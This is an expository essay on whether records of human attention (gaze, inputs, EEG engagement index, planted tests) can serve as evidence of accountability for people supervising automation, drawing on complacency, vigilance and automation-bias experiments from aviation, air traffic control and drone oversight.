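# Human attention as a proxy for accountability in safety-critical automation

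## Why attention is used as a sign of accountability

Safety-critical automation is the use of machines for work in which an error can injure or kill people, such as driving a car, flying an aircraft or searching luggage for explosives. In much of this work, the machine performs the task while a person monitors it and steps in when needed, an arrangement engineers call supervisory control. The person may do almost nothing on an ordinary day, but usually has to explain what went wrong when the machine errs.

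Suppose a parcel drone flies itself across a town while an employee at a desk watches its camera feed and instruments. A storm comes up, an alarm sounds, and the employee has a few seconds to order a landing. The employee does not order one, and the drone falls on a pedestrian. Although the drone's software kept it flying into the storm, the employer, the regulator and perhaps a court will ask the employee what they saw and why they did not act. They will also look for records of where the employee's eyes were in the minutes before the crash, when they last touched the controls, and how long they took to react to the alarm. Organisations in transport, security and medicine use such records of attention to settle questions about accountability, and the argument for doing so is stronger for some purposes than for others.

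### Accountability, responsibility, attentiveness and engagement

Accountability means being liable to explain and justify one's conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. Responsibility is either an obligation that a person holds in advance or their causal or moral share of an outcome. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), a master's thesis on people who work with automation, similarly defines responsibility as an obligation and accountability as a preparedness to account. The drone overseer was responsible for watching the flight from the start of the shift, and is accountable in that they must face questions about it afterwards. A person's share of responsibility may not match the extent to which they are held accountable. A programmer whose mistake caused the drone to crash shares responsibility for the crash even if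 nobody ever calls them to account, and the overseer may have to account for a crash to which they contributed very little.

Attentiveness means directing perception to the information needed to supervise the automation. Engagement means being attentive and also actively thinking about what the automation is doing and whether to intervene. An overseer who reads a drone's altitude every few seconds but never asks whether it is too low is attentive but barely engaged.

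A proxy measure is something observable that people record in place of what they want to know. People use proxies for accountability because it has no obvious direct measure. Wilkins found none in the research literature, so he wrote a question asking participants in a computer game to rate, on a seven-point scale, how prepared they felt to justify their decisions to an interviewer. Participants who expected an interview did not answer significantly differently from those who believed that nobody was collecting data. The study had only 40 participants and could easily have missed a modest difference, but it offers no support for measuring accountability by asking people how accountable they are.

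### The argument and its three uses

The reasoning that leads from accountability to attention has four steps:

1. A person can fairly answer for an outcome only if they could have known what was happening and could have changed it.
2. Both knowing and acting in time require attention to the machine.
3. Attention leaves traces that others can observe, such as eye movements and key presses.
4. The traces are therefore evidence that the person was in a position to answer for the outcome.

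The opening premise is close to what philosophers generally require for moral responsibility. The step from that premise to attention is also fairly secure where supervision happens in real time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. On this account, being able to intervene requires both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to carry it out. An overseer who is not paying attention will lack that understanding when it is needed.

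If attention is necessary for being able to answer for what happened, its absence is strong evidence that the person could not, but its presence is much weaker evidence that they could, since the other requirements may still be missing. Traces of attention, such as gaze and button presses, are also imperfect evidence of attention itself, because people can look without seeing and press buttons out of habit.

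How much these gaps matter depends on what an organisation wants the traces for. An investigator may want evidence that the drone overseer was able to answer for the crash, meaning they had the information and the opportunity to prevent it. Attention is one of several things this requires, and the investigator has to check the others separately.

An employer or a legislator may make attention a duty, so that an overseer who looks away from the screen is at fault for that alone. This fault is simpler to prove after a crash, because nobody has to show that a watchful overseer would have prevented it. But the record of attention is not enough to determine whether the overseer is also to blame for the crash.

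Accountability may also be intended to increase attention. Wilkins proposes it as a remedy for people falling asleep at the wheel of self-driving vehicles even though they know they should stay alert. People who expect to explain themselves may watch more closely, and on this view a rise in attention is a sign that accountability is working. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) share this hope in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, but warn that accountability could backfire. Overseers who must file a report each time they overrule a machine, and who doubt that they could justify doing so, may let a bad output stand even if they are watching closely.

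The same attention record can count both for and against a person. Suppose the records show that the drone overseer was looking out of the window for the whole minute before the alarm. This counts in the overseer's favour when judging their ability to respond, since they did not know what was happening, but it counts against them when judging whether they breached a duty to watch. The natural way to reconcile the two is to ask whether the overseer could have kept watching, which a gaze record cannot establish.

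### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, give the fullest account of what else an overseer needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be the mitigation of risk, and they hold that a person is effective at it if and only if four conditions are met:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button may be enough for a factory robot, and the freedom to disregard a recommendation may be enough in university admissions.
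- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which risk is imminent and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: the person can decide for any available course of action and follow it through.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly.

On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. They add that the conditions come in degrees, and they caution against using their definition as a blueprint for legal responsibility, which varies between areas of law and between countries.

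Attention falls under self-control in this scheme, because overseers must be able to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful and dull that a normal person's mind would inevitably wander. Such a person lacks self-control in the relevant sense and, by the same definition, is not morally responsible for what they miss. If almost anyone would have lost attention in the job held by the overseer at the window, the record of inattention is better evidence against the job's designers than against the overseer.

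Many supervising jobs seem to be of this kind. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to turn to other tasks. This can lead to what psychologists call automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less than the task requires. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further and argues that overseeing wears away the abilities oversight depends on, leaving people least prepared for the rare events in which those abilities matter most.

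Attention also supports epistemic access, since an overseer learns the state of the machine by looking. But looking is not enough if the display is wrong or the overseer has never learned to read it. Nor does attention provide causal power. A person may watch a drone closely but be unable to stop it because the stop button is broken. Sterz and colleagues call such a control a pseudo-option, because the overseer only seems to have influence. Attention does not ensure good intentions either. They imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and deliberately overturns good rankings for applicants of colour, and such an overseer could be very attentive.

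In one military case, several of the conditions failed together. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes how the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three aircrew. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Their displays were confusing and often incorrect, and they lacked training in a highly complex system, so even perfect attention for all ten seconds would have given them little basis for judging whether to veto.

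Some designs limit the person even further. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the term "trivial monitoring" for cases where the human can halt the machine but otherwise has no influence on what it computes. A route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or refuse is an example. They also sort failures of human supervision into five groups: faults in the machine, in the workflow, in the interface between human and machine, in the human, and in outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. Attention measures mostly concern faults in the human. An inquiry that relies on them will tend to find human faults because it has little other data, and the overseer may then become what Elish has called a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over.

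### The moral buffer

Accountability also has a psychological side. Cummings, an engineer writing mainly about weapons and medical systems, argues that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that lets people separate themselves ethically from their actions. In her account, the buffer has two main sources. The interface separates operators physically and emotionally from the people their decisions affect. Operators also begin, often without noticing, to treat the computer as an agent that makes decisions, especially when it acts with great authority and gives little feedback. Once they see it as a legitimate authority, responsibility for the decision seems to lie with the machine.

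Cummings's civilian example is APACHE, a hospital system that helps determine the stage at which treating an illness would be futile. Its designers recommended it only for consultation. Cummings worries that overworked staff will treat its output as the default after repeatedly seeing it give accurate results, and that a doctor could then believe the computer had made the decision to withdraw life support. Such a doctor may still read every figure on the screen carefully. The buffer would weaken engagement without reducing attentiveness, because someone who believes the computer made the decision has less reason to ask whether it is right.

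Much of Cummings's evidence in 2006 came from neighbouring fields. She relies on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. By her figures, 70 per cent of participants refused to give electric shocks to a person they could see, and only 35 per cent refused when the person was remote. Those experiments varied distance and involved no automation. She also cites interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors, but this doesn't show that operators feel less accountable themselves. Her argument also shifts between feeling less accountable and being less accountable, although a doctor who feels that the computer made the decision still has to answer to the family and the hospital.

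A recent experiment, *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing the idea. It had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each participant watched a 40-second video, heard an alarm, and then had up to seven seconds to choose an action. Depending on their group, participants could select all six actions, or only four, two or one, because an AI system had greyed out the rest as unsafe. The researchers designed the last situation so that every action led to a crash, then asked participants how responsible they felt.

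Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible, less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than everyone else. There was no significant difference between participants with two, four and six actions, which suggests that having some choice matters more than the number of options. The group with one action also decided faster and more accurately, as expected, since the AI had removed every wrong answer. All the groups had the same monitoring task, and the reasons participants wrote after each decision indicated that they stayed engaged throughout. A camera recording their faces would probably have shown little difference between people who felt responsible and people who did not.

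It is less clear whom or what participants held responsible instead. The groups did not differ in how responsible they held the AI's developer. The paper is inconsistent about the AI itself, since its abstract reports no change but its statistical tests show a significant difference between people with one option and people with six. The study therefore gives only uncertain support to Cummings's claim that the burden shifts to the computer. The participants were also laypeople in a simulation with nothing at stake, and they reported a feeling of responsibility, which may differ from what a court or an employer would decide.

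### What the measures observe

Organisations and researchers use six broad kinds of measure to judge whether a supervisor is paying attention. They differ in how closely they measure what matters, which is whether the supervisor would notice a failure and respond to it.

| Measure | What it observes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A button press, a hand on a wheel, a click on "approve" | Whether the person looked at or thought about anything |
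| Gaze | Where the eyes or head point, and for how long | Whether the person took in what was there |
| Physiological signals | Changes in brain activity, heart rate or skin | What the person was thinking about |
| Planted tests | Whether the person finds a fault that someone inserted on purpose | Whether they would find a real fault of another kind |
| Review time | How long the person spent before accepting a result | What they did with the time |
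| Detection of real failures | Whether the person caught an actual error | How they will do next time, when errors are rare |

Inputs, such as button presses, are the easiest sign of attention to collect and to produce without thinking. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) makes the point that, in engineering work, a recorded human acceptance does not by itself establish that the accepted item is correct. A rule requiring inputs suits an organisation that wants to enforce a duty, because both sides can agree on whether the person pressed the button. But a button press is poor evidence that the person could have prevented an accident.

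Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Looks Fine to Me* that a supervisor who is continually active may be inspecting carefully or merely following a routine, and that one who gives hardly any input for a while may be reading closely. They conclude that researchers should combine several signals and interpret them in light of the task. Self-reports do not solve the problem, because people can believe they are attentive, and behave as if they were, without examining the parts of the work that need human judgement.

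Detection of real failures is the most direct measure, but often the least available. If a machine errs once in 10,000 cases and a supervisor sees 2,000 cases a year, the supervisor will see one error every five years on average. That is too few for an employer to grade a person on, and in dangerous work the employer would have to wait for an accident. Planted tests supply failures often enough to count, but employers who use them must assume that people treat planted and real faults alike.

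### The EEG engagement index

Physiological signals are attractive where supervisors have little to do with their hands. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, observe that in many complex jobs people make few visible responses despite a good deal of mental activity, so that behaviour gives a poor sample of what they are thinking. The best-known attempt to get at that activity uses electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Software splits the signal into frequency bands and computes the power in each. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, combined three of the bands into an engagement index:

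engagement index = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

In the original version, theta covers 4 to 8 hertz, alpha 8 to 13 and beta 13 to 22, with power averaged over four electrodes at the top and back of the head. The index is based on the idea that beta power rises when the brain is attentive. If an operator's theta and alpha bands each hold 30 per cent of the total power and beta holds 12 per cent, the index is 12 / (30 + 30), or 0.20. If alpha then falls to 20 per cent and beta rises to 20, the index becomes 20 / (30 + 20), or 0.40, and the operator counts as twice as engaged. Bailey and colleagues multiply the ratio by 20, which turns these values into 4 and 8, and recalculate it every two seconds from the latest 20 seconds of data.

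Pope and colleagues at NASA chose the formula by letting each candidate index control how much of a task the machine did. Under negative feedback, a drop in the index gave work back to the person, which was expected to revive their engagement and keep the system stable. Under positive feedback, a drop gave more work to the machine, which was expected to make the system unstable. The index beta / (alpha + theta) produced the expected contrast most strongly.

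Hamann and Carstengerdes (2023) point out in *Don't think twice, it's all right?* that that result rested on six participants. The main weakness of the index is that later studies have not found it to track attention reliably. Hamann and Carstengerdes computed it for 35 people in a cockpit simulator and found no change across four levels of difficulty. In 31 others who worked at one level for about 90 minutes, it fell slightly as they tired. In *Diagnostic Monitoring Of Vigilance Decrement Using EEG Workload Indices*, Kamzanova, Kustubayeva and Matthews (2012) asked 92 students to spend 40 minutes spotting pairs of aircraft on a collision course. The students detected fewer pairs as time went on, but the index showed no systematic decline, so an employer who relied on it would have missed the lapse.

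There is also no natural threshold below which a person counts as disengaged. Kamzanova and colleagues plot group averages between roughly 0.06 and 0.16, which would be about 1 to 3 on the scale that Bailey and colleagues use, where they expect values from 2 to 20. Even a well-calibrated index would not show what the operator is thinking about, so someone absorbed in a private worry might score as highly as someone absorbed in a drone's flight path.

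## Laboratory experiments on automation complacency

Researchers who study automation complacency plant failures in a machine and count how many its supervisors notice. Some have also recorded where the supervisors were looking. Most attention measures rely on a link between watching a machine and catching its errors, and these experiments test that link.

### From incident reports to a definition

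The term "complacency" came from aviation. In the 1970s, analysts at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, used it as a category for incidents. They meant a self-satisfaction that leads people to stop watching because they assume, without good reason, that all is well. Analysts had to infer this state of mind from what the crew said afterwards, or from the fact that the crew had missed something.

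Earl Wiener, a psychologist who studied cockpit automation, asked in a 1981 talk whether the term "complacency" was useful for air safety, and he called for experiments to find out. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes him as saying in the talk that complacency comes from experience, training and knowledge, which should prevent accidents. If that is right, an employer cannot expect to avoid the problem by hiring experienced people.

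Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments that followed. They found no agreed definition of complacency, but they identified three features common to most uses of the term:

- A person is monitoring an automated system.
- The person monitors it less often than some standard requires.
- This has an observable effect on performance, usually a missed failure or a late response.

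Under this definition, complacency depends on how often a drone overseer checks the instruments, not on whether they feel smug or anxious. An anxious overseer who checks too rarely and misses a fault is still complacent. Researchers can record how often someone checks, but they must also say how much monitoring would have been enough. They mostly did not state that standard in the early experiments.

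### The 1993 experiment

The first clear evidence came from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Earlier work had found little sign that an automated aid made people miss more, but it had given participants nothing else to do. Real pilots have several jobs at once, so Parasuraman and his co-authors built a simple flight simulation with three tasks running side by side on a personal computer:

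- In the tracking task, participants used a joystick to keep a moving marker on target.
- In the fuel task, they switched pumps on and off to keep the tanks at the right level.
- In the monitoring task, an automated routine watched a set of gauges and corrected any that went out of range. Participants had to step in when the routine missed one.

Across two experiments, forty people each took part in four 30-minute sessions. The automation consistently detected about 88 per cent of malfunctions for some participants and a little over half for others. For the rest, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes.

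Participants noticed 33 per cent of the malfunctions their automation missed when its reliability was constant, and 82 per cent when its reliability varied. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Other participants, who had only the gauges to watch, noticed nearly every failure regardless of the automation's reliability.

People who had only the gauges to watch saw the failures easily, so the failures were not too faint to see. High reliability can't be the whole explanation for why people missed failures, because the groups with constant automation included people whose automation missed almost half of the malfunctions. In all of those groups, the automation behaved the same way from one ten-minute block to the next. Participants may have settled into a routine of leaving the gauges alone, and the changes in the variable condition may have kept disturbing that routine, although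 the detection figures cannot confirm this.

The participants who missed two thirds of the failures were moving a joystick and switching pumps for the whole session, so a log of their inputs would have shown continuous activity. An employer who used that log as a sign of attention would have concluded that they were alert, which would have been correct only for the two tasks they were doing manually.

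### Rarer failures and experienced operators

An automated system that misses one malfunction in eight is much worse than anything an airline would fly, so the experiment's results might not apply to machines that hardly ever fail. May, Molloy and Parasuraman varied the reliability more widely in another 1993 study and found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even with poor automation, they caught fewer than people who monitored by hand.

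In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman let the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. For some participants the failure came in the first ten minutes, and for others in the last ten. Fewer people caught the late failure, and people who monitored automation alongside other tasks did worse than those who did all the tasks by hand. A single failure is closer to what the supervisor of a reliable machine faces, but it yields only one hit or miss per person. That is enough to compare groups, but it is very little evidence of whether any one participant is a careful supervisor.

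Most of these participants were not professionals. In 2001, Galster and Parasuraman tested general aviation pilots and found that they too detected fewer engine faults when an automated alerting system monitored the engines. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers. They simulated Free Flight, a proposal for pilots to share route decisions with controllers, and gave the controllers an aid that warned of conflicts (pairs of aircraft on course to come too close). The controllers performed better and reported a lower workload while the aid worked, but when it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than without it.

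An employer may reasonably introduce the aid because it helps on most days, but it also makes a controller more likely to miss a conflict on the day it fails. After an accident, an investigator who sees only the missed conflict may compare the controller with an ideal one who used the aid and still checked everything. Few of the controllers in the experiment would have met that standard consistently, although all of them were good at the job.

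Parasuraman and Manzey conclude from studies like these that complacency affects novices and experts alike and that simple practice does not overcome it. Practice with a reliable machine mostly teaches people that it is reliable. Practice that includes failures has had some effect. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults, and let some of them see the aid fail during training. Those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others, but many still skipped some of the necessary checks.

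Trust seems to contribute to complacency. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that people who said they trusted the automation more tended to monitor it less effectively. A third factor, such as workload, could explain this correlation, but the finding fits the idea that people direct their attention where they expect to need it.

### What eye movements show

Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded where the controllers looked. As a group, those who missed the conflict had looked less at the radar display, which showed it. This is the strongest kind of support an eye-tracking study can give for using gaze as a measure, but it is still a correlation. Controllers who had already decided to rely on the aid may have looked less and also thought less about what they saw, in which case making them look more would not have been enough.

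In the 1993 experiment, the gauges were off to one side of the screen, so participants might have missed failures only because they were looking at the tracking task. Later experiments tested this possibility by moving the gauges. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) put them in the centre of the screen, and participants whose automation had constant reliability still missed many failures. The complacency effect also remained when Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) laid the gauges directly over the tracking display, so that participants steering the marker were also looking at the gauges.

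Inattentional blindness is the extreme form of looking without seeing, in which people fail to notice something plainly visible because their attention is on something else. A participant in the Duley experiment had the gauges in view but was attending to the marker. A gaze tracker accurate to a few centimetres could not have shown which of the two the participant was attending to.

Gaze records are therefore better evidence that a controller missed a conflict than that the controller noticed it. Even a lack of glances at the radar is useful evidence only if the investigator knows that the radar was the relevant display. A camera that recorded only whether a person was facing the console would not have distinguished controllers who watched the radar from those who watched the aid.

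These experiments also don't give a threshold. Metzger and Parasuraman compared groups, and a group difference doesn't show how many glances per minute a particular controller needs. Determining that number requires a theory of how often a person ought to look.

### How often should a supervisor check?

Neville Moray, a psychologist, and Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer, argued in 2000 that the complacency experiments had not shown that people were complacent, because a missed failure is not enough to prove it. Someone who supervises a reliable machine while doing other work has good reason to check it only now and then, and even a supervisor who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures that happen between checks. To show complacency, researchers first have to work out the best possible pattern of checking and then show that the person checked less than that. Aerossurance quotes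 their warning that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be poor system design.

A small calculation shows what such a standard looks like. Suppose the drone overseer also has paperwork to do, and each look at the instruments costs 1 unit of lost work. A fault in the drone costs 20 units for every minute that it goes unnoticed. If the overseer checks every T minutes, a fault that starts at a random moment waits T/2 minutes on average before the overseer finds it. The total cost is then:

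cost per minute = 1/T + (faults per minute × 20 × T/2)

Checking less often saves paperwork time and lets faults run longer. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, at this interval:

best interval = √(2 × cost of a check / (faults per minute × cost of a fault per minute))

If the drone develops a fault every 10 minutes on average, the best interval between checks is √(2 / (0.1 × 20)), or 1 minute. If it develops a fault every 1,000 minutes, the best interval is √(2 / (0.001 × 20)), or 10 minutes. A drone that is a hundred times more reliable should therefore be checked a tenth as often.

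| Time between checks | Cost of checking | Cost of late discovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 10 minutes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 30 minutes | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

By this standard, an overseer who checks every 30 minutes is complacent, and one who checks every minute is wasting effort. If an experimenter counts a fault as detected only when the overseer finds it within two minutes, an overseer who checks every 10 minutes, exactly as the calculation requires, will detect 20 per cent of faults. That is lower than the 33 per cent that alarmed readers of the 1993 experiment.

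The standard for how often to check depends on the stakes and the workload. If the drone may fall on somebody, and an unnoticed fault costs 2,000 units a minute, the best interval for the reliable drone goes back to 1 minute. Reliability alone is therefore a poor justification for rare checks in safety-critical work. If the employer adds so much paperwork that each check costs 4 units, the best interval in the original example doubles from 10 minutes to 20. An overseer who then checks half as often is responding sensibly to the costs the employer set. Calling that overseer complacent obscures the question of whose costs should count, since a pedestrian under the flight path would set them differently and a court may well side with the pedestrian.

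The calculation assumes that the overseer knows how often the drone fails and never overlooks a fault during a check. Real overseers have to estimate the failure rate from experience, and when failures are rare they have almost no data. After 500 minutes without a fault, an overseer cannot easily tell a drone that fails every 1,000 minutes from one that will never fail.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A sampling model to ascertain automation-induced complacency in multi-task environments*, worked out a standard of this kind for a flight simulation with one automated task. In their model, unlike in the drone example, the best pattern of checking did not depend on how reliable the automation was. They then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than they could have, which looks like complacency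 by the standard that Moray and Inagaki asked for. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson regard this as inconsistent with complacency, presumably because complacency should make monitoring worse over time.

Their result is hard to reconcile with the finding of Parasuraman and colleagues that detection suffered only after about 20 minutes. Both may hold if people learn to divide their looks between tasks more economically but still catch few failures, since the effort a strategy takes and its detection rate are different measures. Until researchers settle this, the experiments provide stronger evidence that people miss failures in automation of constant reliability when they have other work than they do for any explanation of why.

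The process-plant study by Bahner and her co-authors avoids much of the difficulty. For each fault, the researchers knew which readings a person needed to confirm or reject the aid's diagnosis, so they could judge whether participants had checked enough by counting how many of those readings they looked up. This did not require guessing how much effort checking was worth. Participants generally checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. Some people who checked too little were lucky or caught the error anyway. People can rarely specify so precisely which information a workplace decision needs, but where they can, a record of what the supervisor looked up is better evidence than a record of how long they looked at the screen.

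### Dekker's objection

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticized the concept of automation complacency more broadly. It was their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that sounds like a scientific explanation. They argued that the term replaces one label with another, since attributing a pilot's complacency to overconfidence, boredom or low suspicion doesn't explain how the pilot missed a signal. They also argued that the idea can't be refuted, because an investigator can find complacency behind any missed signal, and that people apply it to situations for which nobody has tested it.

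Aerossurance notes that a widely used scheme for classifying human error lists complacency as an adverse mental state without defining it. In Britain, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75 per cent of the accidents and incidents involving track workers that it examined back to 2005, more than any other factor. Aerossurance suggests that investigators may have been using a convenient label. In a near miss at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, in 2015, a team walked back along a line with trains still running because they had done so safely earlier that day. All of them agreed that complacency was a factor. No automation was involved, and the team's mistake was to treat one safe walk as evidence that the next would be safe. The safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones has proposed describing such cases by how people perceived the risk and how much of it they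 would accept, so that investigators would at least know what to ask.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to this line of criticism in 2008. They defended the neighbouring concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, which Dekker had also attacked, by arguing that researchers can measure these separately and use them to make falsifiable predictions. The same defence works for complacency as Parasuraman and Manzey define it, because laboratory experiments can refute it. Parasuraman and colleagues could have found that people with constant automation did just as well as the others, and they did find that people with a single task showed no complacency.

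The defence of the term "complacency" is weaker outside the laboratory. An investigator who reads about a missed alarm usually has no comparison group and no standard of sufficient checking, which leaves only the bad outcome, the last of the three features in the definition. Dekker is right to criticise that use of the word. The experiments can show that competent people tend to miss failures when they have other tasks and the machine behaves the same way every day, but not that a particular supervisor fell below a reasonable standard.

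### The vigilance decrement

Complacency is easy to confuse with the vigilance decrement, an older finding that people get worse at watching for rare signals the longer they watch. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s, when the British air force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a pointer moving around a blank clock face in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Their performance dropped over a two-hour watch, with much of the loss in the first half hour. They had no automation and no second task, so the decrement can affect people who are only watching, whereas the effect in the 1993 experiment appeared only in people who had other tasks.

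Researchers disagree about why vigilance declines during monitoring. Grier and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, describe the traditional view as one of underload, in which the task is so undemanding that the watcher's arousal falls. They challenge this view with studies in which watchers gave the tedious task high scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about perceived mental workload. Employers might help an underloaded watcher by adding duties, but if watching is itself exhausting, extra duties will make things worse and the watcher needs a break. Extra duties also drew people away from the gauges in the complacency experiments, which is another reason for caution about adding them.

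In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) argue that employers are asking for sustained attention that many people cannot give. They suggest that the limits may be biological, in which case training, motivation and better screens can improve performance only up to a point. They cite a review, with Sharpe as lead author, that found performance falling within 5 to 15 minutes in military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding work. They also cite evidence that experienced meditators' attention still fluctuates and eventually declines, and a study of 10,000 people in which even those at the best age for sustained attention got worse over time. Caffeine and the stimulant modafinil reduce the decline but do not eliminate it.

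This evidence shows that the decline is common and hard to eliminate, but it does not establish a fixed ceiling, as Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge. They say that a drug or a training course might slow the decline or raise the level that a person can sustain, and that nobody has properly compared the two in realistic work. They also accept that motivation has a modest effect and that experienced operators in some control rooms compensate with good strategies. They overstate some of their results by reading effect sizes above 0.70 as meaning that time on the task explains most of the variation in performance. Those effect sizes are partial eta squared, which leaves out variation due to other factors in the analysis, so they can be high even when time explains a much smaller share of the total. The 1993 participants who had only the gauges to watch did very well throughout 30-minute sessions,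 so a rapid decline is not universal. It probably depends on how conspicuous the signals are and how often they come.

Sharpe and colleagues' practical argument holds even if there is no biological limit on how long people can stay alert. If employers have no dependable way to keep people alert for hours, the fact that one might exist in principle makes little difference to how a shift should be designed. Sharpe and colleagues want limits on how long anyone monitors without a break, and they observe that safety-critical industries have no agreed limits based on the research. They also want people to rotate between jobs, and machines to hand back control gradually, with a summary of what has been happening, because the operator's mind may have been elsewhere. When a tired operator has watched a poor display for several hours and missed something, they regard this mainly as a design failure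 that the employer could have foreseen.

That position shifts some of the blame without removing the operator's duties. An operator who skips an available break, or plays a game on a phone in the first two minutes of a watch, cannot blame the limits of human attention. Those limits are often a fair defense for an operator who misses a signal in the third hour, and whoever wrote the shift pattern is then more accountable. Adding a second watcher may not solve the problem. Sharpe and colleagues warn that each team member may assume a colleague or the machine will catch the failure, and they know of very little research on how teams that work with AI divide up the watching.

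They also support using sensors that estimate a person's attention from brain activity or pupil size, so that a machine can take over more work, or give some back, when attention drops. Such estimates will sometimes be wrong, as the record of the EEG engagement index suggests. If a false alarm gives an alert operator an unnecessary break, the employer loses a few minutes, but the same false alarm in a disciplinary file could get the operator fired. A sensor may therefore be accurate enough for scheduling breaks but not for deciding who was at fault.

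## Experiments on whether accountability makes people more attentive

In the 1990s, Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA, studied why people with an automated aid miss things they would otherwise see. They then tried to reduce these errors by telling some participants that they would have to account for their work. Wilkins's proposal to use accountability to keep people attentive builds on their research.

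Skitka and Mosier called the problem automation bias, which means using an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, as when a drone overseer overlooks a failing battery because no alarm sounded. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid even though other evidence contradicts it, as when an overseer ditches a healthy drone in a river because the computer recommended it, while every instrument read normal.

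### Errors with and without an aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. They steered with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into a red zone. Each student faced 100 waypoint and gauge events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. Half of the students also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

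The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

The students with the aid nevertheless did better overall. The figures for the 12 events on which the aid failed come from subtracting the first row of Skitka's results from the last:

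| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid gained the students about 11 correct responses and lost them about six. An employer who cared only about the total would keep it, which is reasonable if every error is equally serious. But after an accident, investigators will ask the overseer about the one event the aid missed, and the students with the aid did much worse on such events than those who worked alone.

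The two groups found the task equally difficult and said they had tried equally hard. Asking the students about their effort would therefore not have warned an employer of the omission errors.

Skitka also asked the students who had the aid whether it had allowed them to off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints. Those who agreed more strongly made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). If handing responsibility to the aid causes errors, making people answer for the result might prevent those errors. But Skitka asked the question after the flights, and students who had simply followed the aid may have described this as off-loading responsibility.

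The report is inconsistent about how the students' opinion of the aid affected their errors. Skitka writes that those who thought it most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in her table show that students made fewer errors of both kinds if they thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often. The table is more plausible, because people who expect an aid to fail have a reason to check it.

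### Telling people to check

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several simpler remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. She told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group that they had to. A third group also had to check, but Skitka first explained what omission and commission errors were and how people come to make them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction from the aid.

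Only the explanation reduced commission errors. Students who received it made 2.59 out of a possible six, compared with 3.31 among those who only had to check and 3.84 among those who could check but did not have to. The on-screen prompt had no effect, and neither did a second crew member, even though Skitka had told both members of each pair that they were responsible for monitoring. None of the remedies reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

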